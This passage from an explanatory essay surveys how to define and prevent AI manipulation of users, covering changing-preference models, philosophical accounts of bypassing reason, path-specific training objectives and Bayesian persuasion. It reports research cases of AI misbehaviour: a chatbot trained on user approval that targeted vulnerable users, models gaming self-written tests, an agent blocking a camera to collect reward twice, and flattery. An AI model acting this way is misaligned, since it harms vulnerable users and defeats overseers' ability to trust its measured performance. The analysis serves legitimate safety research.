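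A defender of moment-by-moment ratings might object that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is really so bad, the original Bob should rate it far below −100. To deter a system that plans three steps ahead, he would have to rate exposure below −170, and for ten steps below −800. The paper's answer is that this amounts to strategic voting. If the original Bob may adjust his ratings to get the outcome he wants, so may the influenced Bob, who would raise his own in reply, and the ratings would never settle.

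Adding up ratings also assumes that 100 from one version of Bob is worth the same as 100 from another. In another of the paper's examples, a person in their ordinary state rates inaction 5 and influence 0. Once influenced, they rate both 20 points higher, giving inaction 25 and influence 20. Both versions prefer inaction, yet over three steps, influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, against 15 for leaving them alone. A system that maximizes the total would therefore influence the person, against both versions' preferences, because the influenced version gives higher ratings.

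Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives and creates others. A system that plans only one step ahead would leave the original Bob alone. It would also choose clickbait, because its planning counts the click but not the later loss of trust. YouTube looked into longer planning partly for that reason. It is also hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. If a recommender picks each video by its predicted effect on the whole viewing session, and engineers keep retraining it on the results, it can end up with the same policy as one that plans the whole session.

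### Approval after the fact

The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles the bottom row of Bob's table. People compare finished responses, so they rate each one after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models flatter users, since flattery can win the comparison.

In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) describes a related experiment in which researchers took a model with safety training and trained it further to get a thumbs-up from users. Its reward rose, but in rare cases it behaved harmfully. The talk's example is a user called Pedro, whose stored profile mentioned a methamphetamine addiction. Developers have changed their methods since this 2024 experiment, but the result bears on the endorsement test. A thumbs-up is a person's approval, and the model learned to get approval from a vulnerable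 person by treating them badly.

Even if we consider only a person's present approval, their choices and feelings can conflict. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports studies from the UK's AI Security Institute that followed people over time and found that they sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Their choices suggest that they endorse the companion more over time, while their feelings during use suggest that they endorse it less.

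### Why not trust the original person?

The obvious remedy for Alice and Bob is to use the preferences they had before the system began influencing them. If the objective ignores any change in their preferences, the system seems to have nothing to gain by changing them.

Carroll and colleagues show that this is wrong with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which they call the writer's curse. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. By the initial Derek's ratings, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, although as a poet he rates his life at −10 for every step. The system has an incentive to change Derek even though its objective doesn't count the change, because getting the life he wants also changes him. Using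 the preferences he would have developed without the system leads to the same policy, since without a push he never finds out that he dislikes being a poet.

One could object to the example because people do sacrifice happiness for ambitions, and an unhappy poet has not obviously made a mistake. But the objective rewards an assistant for holding Derek to that sacrifice after he has come to regret it, which is different from Derek choosing it himself.

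Optimizing for a person's initial preferences can also trap them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep exposing him to conspiracy content. If he somehow stopped being a conspiracy theorist, the system would gain by turning him into one again. A therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought would encourage those patterns, even if the user was about to question them. Relearning the person's preferences periodically may not help, because someone held in one state will report that they want to stay in it.

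The sensible answer comes from the original self in Bob's case, but in Derek's it comes from the unhappy poet he becomes only if the assistant does the wrong thing. A rule that always trusts the earlier self, or always trusts the later one, therefore gets one of the two cases wrong.

### No version worse off than under inaction

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and propose one that avoids choosing between the versions. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

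E[total *R*(θ) under π] ≥ E[total *R*(θ) under inaction], for every reachable θ.

The objective requires every version of the person that some policy could produce to rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as inaction. Inaction always meets this requirement, so to avoid settling for it when something better is available, the objective also rules out a policy if another qualifying policy is better for one version and at least as good for the rest. It doesn't require comparing one version's ratings with another's, so a version that gives higher ratings has no extra influence.

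This is what each objective recommends for Bob, who starts in his original state, and for Derek.

| What the system maximises | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| ratings at each moment | expose him | leave him alone |
| ratings by the final self | expose him | push him to write until the last step, then stop |
| ratings by the initial self | leave him alone | push him to write |
| ratings by the selves he would have had without the system | leave him alone | push him to write |
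| ratings at each moment, with influence ruled out | leave him alone | leave him alone |
| the next rating only | leave him alone | push him to write |
| ratings by one chosen self | depends on the self | depends on the self |
| no self worse off than under inaction | leave him alone | leave him alone |

The odd recommendation for Derek in the second row presumably works because he returns to his old ambition when the pushing stops, so the ambitious Derek looks back and approves of the poetry.

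Only two objectives leave both men alone without someone deciding in advance which self is the right one. One forbids all influence, and the other, the desirability rule, allows some. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The assistant can persuade Taylor to choose either career, or it can do nothing. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all rate being stuck as the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career. But the rule does not determine which one, and whichever the assistant picks, its influence will lead Taylor to think it picked correctly.

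The rule often permits only inaction, because any reachable version of the person can veto a policy. Each time the system exposes Bob, the original Bob's total falls by 110 compared with inaction, and nothing in the model can offset that loss. The influenced Bob does much worse under inaction, with a total of −300 against 300, but he can't veto it, because inaction is the standard that every other policy has to meet. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule risks privileging inaction, and say that if no other policy passes, developers might ask whether to build the system at all.

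The veto also extends to versions of the person that only bad behaviour could produce. Suppose a mathematics tutor could ridicule a pupil until she hated the subject so much that she would prefer no lessons to good ones. The rule then forbids the good lessons, even if the tutor would never ridicule anyone. The more ways a system has of changing people, the more versions can veto its actions, and the less it may do. One could exclude versions that only illegitimate influence can produce, but that requires knowing which influence is legitimate, which is the question the rule was meant to avoid.

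Defining inaction is a problem for this rule too, because a news feed, for example, has to show something. In their clickbait example, the researchers count showing ordinary news as inaction because a feed ranked by users' votes would show it by default, but they concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### The same numbers with another story

The values for inaction came from the second example, in which Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised she wants them even on days when she is too tired to want them.

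Diana's model has the same actions, transitions and ratings as Bob's, with only the labels changed. An objective that uses only the model must therefore either expose Bob and nudge Diana or leave them both where they are. If the right answer is to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, every such objective gets one of them wrong. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even when a correct answer exists, the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify it.

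The reversal is less clear-cut than it may sound. The researchers assume for the sake of argument that nudging Diana is right, but they worry that it would be paternalistic. In their own judgement, they label leaving her tired as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess. Their argument requires only that someone could reasonably treat the two cases differently, and surely many people would.

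An obvious objection is that if we think differently about Bob and Diana, there is a reason, and a better model would include it. The paper concedes part of this, but replies that nobody can elicit everything relevant from people and turn it into ratings, so systems will in practice learn similar numbers for cases that deserve different treatment. Both the objection and the reply seem right. The argument shows that ratings by different versions of a person are not enough by themselves. It doesn't rule out formal models of manipulation, since one could add variables for how the influence works or whether the person's new beliefs are true.

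*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, resembles Bob's case in reverse. Participants had already endorsed a theory, and the chatbot knew how strongly they believed it on a scale from 0 to 100. Some versions of the chatbot were told to persuade the person to stop believing the theory, and another was told to provide accurate information about the evidence. A believer who would rather not be argued with is in much the same position as the original Bob, yet many readers will feel that the chatbot may argue with them anyway. If two versions of the chatbot changed someone's mind to the same degree, the definition of influence would not distinguish between them, because it compares only the path of the person's cognitive states, not what caused them to change.

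### Asking a wiser version

If neither the earlier nor the later self is a dependable judge, perhaps the right judge is a version of the person better placed than either. Carroll and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher Roderick Firth, who in 1952 described an ideal observer who knows and perceives everything. Richard Brandt's more modest version, from 1959, is someone well informed, impartial and calm who is otherwise normal. In AI safety the best-known proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), on which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Yudkowsky had humanity as a whole in mind, but the idea applies to one person too. It gives plausible answers in the easy cases. If they were calm and well informed, Bob would presumably not be grateful for the conspiracy theories,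 and Diana might be grateful for the nudge.

The main objection is that nobody can consult this idealised person, whether it is Firth's omniscient observer or Brandt's less idealised one. Developers could try to infer the ideal preferences from what real people say and do by correcting for their mistakes, but they would need to know which choices were mistakes. Theoretical work has shown that one cannot, in general, learn both a person's preferences and their biases from behaviour alone. For example, someone who keeps losing at chess might be a bad player or might be trying to lose.

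One reply is that a standard can be useful even if nobody ever meets it. We can know that an omniscient Bob would object to being told lies without consulting one, because by definition he wouldn't believe them. This reply covers influence that works by misinformation, but it helps less with Alice. A perfectly informed Alice might choose the diet or the fast food, depending on how much she cares about her health compared with her dinner, and her two selves disagree about that.

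Knowing the ideal self's preferences would not make it safe to maximise them either. Carroll and colleagues point out that the writer's curse applies to any fixed set of preferences. The actions that score best by an ideal self's standards could move the actual person further from that ideal.

Another objection is that reflection can be steered. If the system under judgement supplies the information and questions a person reflects on, it can influence the verdict as well as the behaviour. An assistant that has talked Alice out of her diet could then guide her through a review of her relationship with food, and she might end up sure that she had been too hard on herself. Taking the system away while she reflects is a partial answer. It would work perfectly for Bob, because one step of inaction brings the original Bob back. It works less well for lasting changes. If a year with a companion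 chatbot has altered what someone wants from their friends, a month without it may not undo that, and the altered person would still be the one reflecting. It would also help if several people or sources prompted the reflection separately, because if Alice reaches the same view with her doctor, her sister and a rival company's assistant, it is harder to attribute the view to any one of them.

### Preferences about preferences

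People also have preferences about what they want, often called meta-preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish that she didn't. Meta-preferences seem close to what we mean by endorsement, since they let someone approve or disapprove of a change in themselves.

The changing-reward model captures preferences about how one's own views change only indirectly. *R*(θ) rates an action and the resulting change in the world, but not a change from one cognitive state to another. Bob can therefore rate "show me conspiracy theories" at −100, but he can't specify that he would accept becoming a believer through good evidence but not through constant repetition. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting reward functions rate changes between reward functions, which might capture autonomy better.

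Using meta-preferences would be an improvement, but they change too. The influenced Bob already wants to go on seeing conspiracy theories even if he stops believing them, and if he could express more, he would no doubt say he is glad his views changed. The two Bobs would therefore still disagree, but about what they want to want. Meta-preferences help most when the versions of a person agree about how they should change but disagree about where they should end up. Both Bobs might accept, for example, that nobody should hide evidence from them.

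Nora Ammann's work on "legitimate value change" starts from the same difficulty. Human values are malleable, so an AI system that respects someone's values can't simply freeze them, and some account is needed of which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues cite Ammann on how hard it is to specify which changes are legitimate, and offer their desirability rule as a way to avoid having to do so.

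### Choosing for changing selves

Philosophers had already studied this problem outside AI, because people often make choices that will change them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that someone deciding whether to have a child cannot know beforehand what it will be like and may come to care about different things as a result. Approval in advance is then a weak kind of endorsement even without manipulation. It is weaker still if the influence is hidden, since, as the 2023 survey by Carroll and colleagues notes, nobody can consent to an influence they are unaware of. Paul and Cass Sunstein later applied the point to nudges, which their defenders justify as making people better off "as judged by themselves". That standard is unclear if the nudge changes what people care about, because their judgment before the nudge may differ from their judgment after it.

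In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person decide by combining the values of their past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. In a simplified version for Bob, the original Bob rates exposure at −300 and inaction at 30 over three steps, while the influenced Bob rates them at 300 and −300. With equal weights, exposure averages 0 and inaction −135, so the system should expose him. Inaction scores higher only if the original Bob has more than about 65% of the weight.

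Few people would be happy to let Bob's fate depend on that number. The method may suit a person choosing for themselves, who can decide how much their future self matters, but it suits a company less well. The influenced Bob will exist only if the company creates him, so giving him any weight lets the company count the approval its influence would produce as a reason to influence Bob. Weighing one self's ratings against another's also requires the ratings to be on the same scale, and Carroll and colleagues try to stay neutral on whether they are.

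### Looking for endorsement in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how language models can disempower users in everyday use, uses endorsement to classify conversations. It does not count a user's value judgements as distorted if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents their values, even if their position has changed. Nor does it count them as distorted if the AI helps the user articulate values they already held. Regret also matters, but only if the user regrets the values themselves, not just the bad outcome of acting on a chatbot's advice. The regret must also stem from the AI's influence in that conversation, not from therapy, religion or other people.

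These distinctions are sensible, and they would separate Bob from Diana if only one of them reflected. The weak point is the feeling of authenticity, because the Anthropic study of professional analysts found that people can feel a conclusion is their own when an AI has swayed them towards it. Requiring visible reflection as well makes the criterion stricter, but it captures only the reflection that a user types.

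Asking people directly would be more informative than reading their conversations, provided they are asked at the right times. Researchers could describe the influence to people beforehand and ask whether they would accept it, then ask again right afterwards and after some weeks away from the system. A comparison group that never used the system would show how much people's answers change without it. If Alice objected beforehand, approved right afterwards and objected again after weeks away, that would be good evidence that the assistant had produced her approval. If she still approved weeks later, she might have changed her mind for good reasons, or the influence might have lasted. Counting regrets cannot distinguish these cases either, because someone fully won over by a chatbot would not report any.

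## Influence that passes through the person's reasoning

If Alice still approves of her fast-food habit weeks after she stops using the assistant, we can't tell from her approval whether she changed her mind for good reasons, because that depends on how the assistant influenced her. Many writers therefore exempt influence that works through a person's own reasoning, whatever the person wanted before or wants afterwards, and count only influence that bypasses it as manipulation. The exemption would cover the software that teaches mathematics, which changes students' beliefs by helping them understand the subject.

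### Bypassing reason

The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Akbulut and colleagues similarly describe manipulation as circumventing informed reasoning. It is difficult to define what counts as circumventing someone's reasoning.

Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, considers a strict reading and a loose one. On the strict reading, the influence produces behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Hardly anything that people call manipulation works like that. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually deliberated, and the guilt was one of the things she weighed. On the loose reading, it is enough that something non-rational enters the deliberation.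 That covers guilt trips, but it also covers appeals to the Golden Rule, which ask people to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end. (A reading in between, on which the influence escapes conscious reasoning, amounts to the covertness condition.)

If we count fitting emotions as part of reason, then fear is a rational response to a picture of diseased lungs, but we still need to know which emotional appeals are fitting. Noggle points out that this is close to the question the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to answer.

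Klenk finds the same two faults using other cases. Peer pressure and charm are forms of manipulation but don't seem to bypass anyone's rationality. If bypassing rationality means bypassing conscious deliberation, testimony does so, because people often take a credible source at its word. So do mental shortcuts such as picking the option one recognises, which is sensible when recognition is correlated with quality. But a traveller who trusts a local's directions to the station is not being manipulated.

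To deal with the missing cases, the ethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby divides manipulation into two kinds. "Reason-bypassing" influence works outside a person's awareness, while "reason-countering" influence triggers emotions or desires that the person is aware of, even if they contradict the person's considered judgement. The second kind covers guilt trips, but the division does not help with the cases that the idea wrongly includes. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), which draws on this division, concedes that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice because many interactions contain both. Its example is a fitness coach who cites scientifically proven health benefits to get a client to exercise. The same coach could easily add emotional pressure with a remark about the client's waistline.

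Some recent accounts require only that manipulation make someone respond worse to reasons, not that it bypass their reasoning. Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators exploit a person's ability to act on reasons to undermine their efforts to respond to those reasons well. Noggle objects that "reasons" might mean the reasons people think they have, the reasons that bear on their own good, or moral reasons, and that the accounts can't be assessed until someone specifies which.

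### Reasoning as a path in the graph

Causal models make the exemption more exact. One variable in the graph stands for the person's reasoning. Only influence that reaches the person's behaviour through that variable is exempt.

In the film case, we split the viewer's response into two steps. The offer first affects the viewer's judgement of whether they would enjoy the film and, separately, a craving. Either can then lead the viewer to watch. A film that suits the viewer works through judgement, while the addictive film works through craving. If we ignore the craving path, the taste-matching rule still earns 1 and the addictive rule earns nothing. Looking at paths therefore has the advantage of separating two rules that incentive and intent put in the same class in the one-evening model.

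In 2001, the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the path-specific effect, which measures influence along some causal paths but not others. It requires an action, a default action to compare it with, and a choice of paths. The change from the default to the action spreads only along the chosen paths, and along all other paths variables respond as if the default had happened. The effect is the resulting difference in the outcome.

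Suppose a chatbot sells flood insurance. Its message can include accurate figures on local flooding as evidence, and its tone can be calm or alarming. The customer's chance of buying depends on both the evidence and the tone.

| | Calm tone | Alarming tone |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Evidence | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The chatbot sends evidence in an alarming tone, and the default message is calm and has no evidence. The total effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With *m* for the message, *m̄* for the default, *E* for the evidence the customer sees and *T* for the tone, the effect along the evidence path is

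P(buy with *E* under *m* and *T* under *m̄*) − P(buy with *E* and *T* under *m̄*) = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

On this calculation, half of the chatbot's influence passed through reasoning and the other half did not. But we could also measure what the evidence contributed while keeping the alarming tone the chatbot actually used. Removing the evidence then lowers the chance of buying from 0.8 to 0.2, so the evidence contributed 0.6. That is the whole effect, which leaves nothing to count as manipulation.

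The two answers differ because evidence and tone interact. Tone alone has an effect of 0 and evidence alone has an effect of 0.3, so the remaining 0.3 of the total appears only when both are present. The choice of default determines which path gets that 0.3, and a company would prefer the evidence path. If every insurer's messages are alarming, the company could say that the proper default is an alarming message without evidence, and the evidence path would then account for the full 0.6.

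### How the graph represents the person

The verdict also depends on how many variables represent the customer's mind. A modeller who wants a simple graph might draw one node for belief, with one arrow from the message to belief and another from belief to the purchase. All influence then passes through belief. If the modeller treats belief as the product of reasoning, the chatbot's whole effect is exempt, however alarming its tone.

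A finer graph separates reasoning about the evidence from salience, meaning how vivid the danger seems to the customer. With this graph, the calm default gives the answer of 0.3 above. But in this example an alarming tone produces no sales by itself, so perhaps it works by making customers read figures they would otherwise have skimmed. A modeller who believed this would draw arrows from tone to attention and from attention to reasoning, so the tone would influence the purchase only through reasoning.

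| Graph | Effect through reasoning | Effect by other paths |
|---|---|---|
| one node for belief | 0.6 | 0 |
| separate nodes for reasoning and salience, calm default | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| tone raises attention, which feeds reasoning | 0.6 | 0 |

The same four probabilities could also arise because alarm stops customers from asking whether the policy is overpriced. Randomising evidence and tone wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, so researchers would also have to measure an intermediate step, such as how long customers read or whether they compare prices. Even if alarm did make people read more carefully, the graph wouldn't show whether fear is an acceptable way to get a person to think. Someone would have to decide that before it could be recorded there.

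One proposal tries to define the boundary of the person without relying on the modeller's idea of reasoning. It builds on Andrew Critch's formal work on boundaries and uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once the state of the blanket is known, the outside carries no further information about the inside. A bacterium's membrane is roughly such a blanket. Its channels let some things in, and anything that pierces the membrane bypasses them. For a person, the membrane would include the senses and the way the person interprets what they take in. Influence that comes in through the membrane is acceptable, because the person could have kept it out. Manipulation, or at least the irresistible sort, would be influence that reaches the inside directly.

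Tom Everitt, who works on causal models of AI incentives, has objected that the membrane is hard to define in the way the proposal needs. An addictive film and a good argument both come in through the eyes and ears, and the membrane would have to block the film but let the argument through. He questions how much the Markov blanket adds to the analysis, though he doesn't rule the approach out.

I find no reply to this that avoids the original difficulty. The membrane can include interpretation as well as the senses, but people interpret alarming messages too, so we would still need to know which interpretations count as letting something in.

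The proposal therefore moves the question from reasoning to the membrane without answering it.

### Training a system to ignore a path

Farquhar and colleagues turn the path-specific effect into an objective for training. Its purpose is to protect the delicate parts of the world, and they list five possible reasons why it can be hard to write a reward for such a part:

- There may be no ethical ranking of its values, as with political views.
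- Designers may have a ranking but be unable to describe it.
- The agent may be able to tamper with whatever enforces the reward.
- The law may forbid such a reward, as when deliberately moving a market price would count as market manipulation.
- Designers may want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

With *Z* for the delicate state, *a* for an action and *ā* for the default action, the agent maximises

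E[*U* under *a*, with *Z* as it would be under *ā*].

The agent still earns reward for what its action achieves by other routes. But *Z* has the same value in the calculation whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. In the graph, this removes every arrow through which the action could reach *Z*, so no path runs from the decision through *Z* to the utility, and the instrumental control incentive disappears.

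Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways for designers to fill in *Z*.

| Default | How designers get the value of *Z* | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| policy baseline | simulate what would happen under a policy they trust | they can simulate the whole system well |
| state baseline | apply a rule for how *Z* usually changes | they know how *Z* tends to evolve |
| fixed state | keep *Z* as it is now | they can record *Z* and expect it to change little |

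Whichever value the designers use, it must not depend on the agent's own choice, even indirectly. Suppose the designers of the insurance chatbot treat the customer's alarm as delicate and fix it at the calm level. The chatbot then earns 0.5 for sending evidence and 0.2 for sending none, whatever its tone, so it has no reason to alarm anyone. If they fix the alarm at the high level, it earns 0.8 with evidence and 0.2 without. Tone still makes no difference, but evidence now adds 0.6 instead of 0.3, so if gathering the figures lowered its reward by 0.4, the chatbot would gather them only under this default. If the designers used the alarm that the chatbot's message actually caused, evidence would earn 0.8 in an alarming tone and 0.5 in a calm one, and the chatbot would again have an incentive to frighten customers.

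In the paper's worked example, which does not involve persuasion, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can barge them into the river. The person's position is the delicate state. The researchers score each agent by its ordinary reward, then again with a penalty of 11 for barging. The penalty represents what the designers really care about, and the agent never sees it.

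| Agent | What it does | Average reward | Average with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| path-specific | takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| path-specific, with one action in ten random | takes the long way, or the short way if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent computes its reward as if the person were still on the path, so the short way earns no reward and the agent has no reason to barge. The third agent sometimes barges by accident, and then takes the short way because the path is clear. Farquhar and colleagues say this is often what we want, because the agent adapts to the world without using the person as a means. It is less attractive for a recommender, because a system that hooked a viewer by accident would have no reason to undo the habit and could go on to benefit from it.

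Treating all of a person's beliefs as delicate would go much further than exempting reasoning. If mathematics software were rewarded for a student's correct answers, but its designers held the student's knowledge at a default, it would gain nothing by teaching. To keep the incentive to teach and remove the incentive to frighten, designers need a graph that separates what students understand from how they feel. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into variables, that psychological states are hard to observe, and that deciding what counts as delicate is an ethical decision. Experiments also cannot identify the path-specific effect without further assumptions, except for effects within a single step. Designers can, however, compute it in a simulation.

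### Not trying to influence, and trying not to

An agent with a path-specific objective does not try to influence the delicate state, but it does not try to avoid influencing it either. If the smoker's app is penalized for departures from the baseline, it gains from a relapse. If the designers instead treated the smoker's desire for cigarettes as delicate, the app would gain nothing from a relapse, but it would also have no incentive to help the smoker quit by weakening that desire.

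An agent that isn't trying to change something may still change it, so the method is safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare a manipulable but stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if you press the right spots but survives rough handling. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are influenced in many directions. Stability could fail, they note, if the content that a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them. A system that optimises only for interest would then radicalise the user, even though it gains nothing from the change.

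A 2022 simulation shows the limits of the method, because it was not stable. It had 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, neural networks recommended articles to a sample of users and received a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked became more loyal and so appeared more often, and users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Every ten steps, the training process replaced the worst networks with copies of the best. That selection rewarded networks that had made their users more predictable, even if no network planned to. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but let the networks influence loyalty, since they thought it acceptable to win loyalty through good service.

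They then changed the score that decided which networks to copy, calculating it as if users' preferences had followed one of the three defaults. Averaged over 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slowing it slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, and loyalty changed at about the same rate as before.

But preferences still drifted. Some drift occurred even with completely random recommendations, because the simulated users always grew fonder of what they saw. An accurate recommender made preferences drift faster, since it showed each type of user the same topics more often. A rival method moved the networks to new sets of users at every step. This slowed the drift at first, but it also made the networks more accurate, and the drift ended up larger.

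The result depends on how people are assumed to behave as well as on the training method. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who respond to the drift, where a user who gradually cuts back on the platform drifts back to their original opinion. Presumably some real users respond this way and others don't. No one can prove in general that a state is stable, because its stability depends on how ordinary behaviour affects it.

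Treating a variable as delicate may also fail to protect it. An earlier paper on a system that maximises clicks, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), proposed rewarding the system for predicted clicks that ignore any change in the user's opinions. It cautioned that an incentive on one variable might lead to the same decisions as an incentive on another. In the two-evening film case, for example, designers could treat the viewer's habit as delicate but still reward the algorithm for loyalty. If viewers are loyal because the films are addictive, the algorithm will still show those films.

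### Tests since 2022

Later experiments have tried to remove control incentives from language models, though usually to protect the system's own evaluation rather than a person's mind. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained models so that each action earned only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it would be later. They prove that such an agent has no instrumental control incentive over later states and rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it such an incentive over all of them.

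In one experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code. It earned more reward when its code passed more of those test cases. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With the new method, the measured reward was lower and the code was better, although the feedback at each step was the same.

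The method leaves the agent with an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for instance by making a bad action look promising. It also doesn't help with misbehaviour that is rewarded in a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. The researchers found that the problem the method is meant to prevent can return if the approval depends on the real consequences of an action.

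*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests MONA with approval from a trained classifier instead of a perfect overseer. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, an agent can block a camera and then collect its reward twice. In the original study's released results, an ordinary agent does this 91.5% of the time and a MONA agent never does. With the best learned overseer, the agent didn't cheat either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with perfect approval. These results mostly show an agent that avoided cheating by doing very little. Heath's training runs were very short, so longer training might close much of the gap in task completion.

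The thumbs-up experiment with the user called Pedro involved simulated users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) adds the more worrying result that even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A path-specific objective for such a model would have to hold the user's vulnerable state at a default while still rewarding helpful replies, but a thumbs-up doesn't record whether the user gave it because of their vulnerability or because the reply was helpful.

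### When the person's reasoning works perfectly

The exemption assumes that influence through good reasoning isn't manipulation. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) argues that such influence can be manipulative. For example, a politician who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to win religious voters. He relies on their ability to infer that he shares their values, so he doesn't bypass their reasoning, though one could say he subverts it by giving them a false premise.

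Gorin's other cases involve no false premise. In one, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and gains your trust by giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, but has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In another, a candidate who cares only about global warming adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them well and wins. We can suppose that the popular policies are also the right ones. In both cases people do what they have good reason to do, and do it for that reason, yet Gorin thinks they have been manipulated. A manipulator chooses reasons for their effect rather than their quality, and good reasons are sometimes the most effective.

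A defender of the exemption could answer that someone hides something in each case. You don't know about the planned lie, and voters don't know what the candidate really cares about. Covertness could therefore explain why the cases seem manipulative. A case where nobody hides anything would be a harder test of the exemption.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask whether someone can gain by choosing what information a perfectly rational person receives, when that person knows that the choice was made "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit". In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both initially believe that the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor designs the investigation, for example by choosing which tests to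 order and which witnesses to call, and the law requires him to report the full result honestly. The judge knows exactly how he designed it.

With no investigation, the judge always acquits, because innocence is more likely. A perfect investigation would reveal every defendant's guilt or innocence, and she would convict 30% of them. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt for three in seven innocent defendants. It points to guilt in

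0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

of all cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, so on seeing this result the judge updates her probability of guilt to 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. At that point she is indifferent between the verdicts, and the model assumes that she then convicts. If the result points to innocence, she knows for certain that the defendant is innocent.

| Investigation | Convictions | Judge is right |
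|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 70% |
| the prosecutor's choice | 60% | 70% |
| fully informative | 30% | 100% |

The judge is right 70% of the time because she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty and acquits another 40% who are innocent. She would be right just as often with no investigation. The prosecutor has made the evidence just strong enough to leave her indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so it changes her verdicts without making them more accurate. Being more sceptical wouldn't help her, because she already draws the right conclusion from what she sees. Her average belief across all cases is still 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0), as it must be for anyone who updates correctly. The prosecutor can only choose how the evidence spreads her beliefs around that average.

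Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that the sender gains whenever the receiver would not already do what the sender wants and small changes in her belief would not change her action. Most customers who are not planning to buy something meet both conditions.

In a causal graph, the investigation affects the report, the report affects the judge's belief, and her belief determines the verdict. The prosecutor's choice leads to a conviction only through her correct reasoning, so the exemption applies to him. He also passes the disclosure test, since the judge already knows his policy. Whether she is worse off depends on the baseline. She loses nothing compared with no investigation, but loses 30 percentage points of accuracy compared with a full one. The innocent defendants she convicts are clearly worse off, but the prosecutor was not trying to influence them.

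The prosecutor's influence seems different in kind from that of someone who investigates to find out what happened, even though the judge got true information, used it well and could not have complained that anyone misled her. Some readers will be content to call it persuasion, as the article's title does. Klenk's indifference criterion separates the two kinds of influence, because the prosecutor chose his method to win convictions and not to reveal reasons to the judge. The criterion depends on why he chose the evidence, which we can't learn by tracing how the evidence affected the judge's reasoning.

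A stricter exemption could require the influencer to supply all the relevant evidence, but no one can do that, and a chatbot that tried would be useless. Chatbots have to select, and a sales chatbot that selects true facts by how well they sell is in the same position as the prosecutor. It also has an advantage over him, because its customers do not know how it chooses. Even if developers trained it to avoid every influence except the kind that passes through reasoning, it would still have an incentive to choose facts by how well they sell.

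## The same cases under different definitions

A sales chatbot that chooses which true facts to mention by how well they sell is manipulative under some definitions but not others. The same goes for many familiar cases. Applying several definitions to the same cases shows which condition causes each disagreement and what we would need to find out to settle it.

Five definitions cover most of the range:

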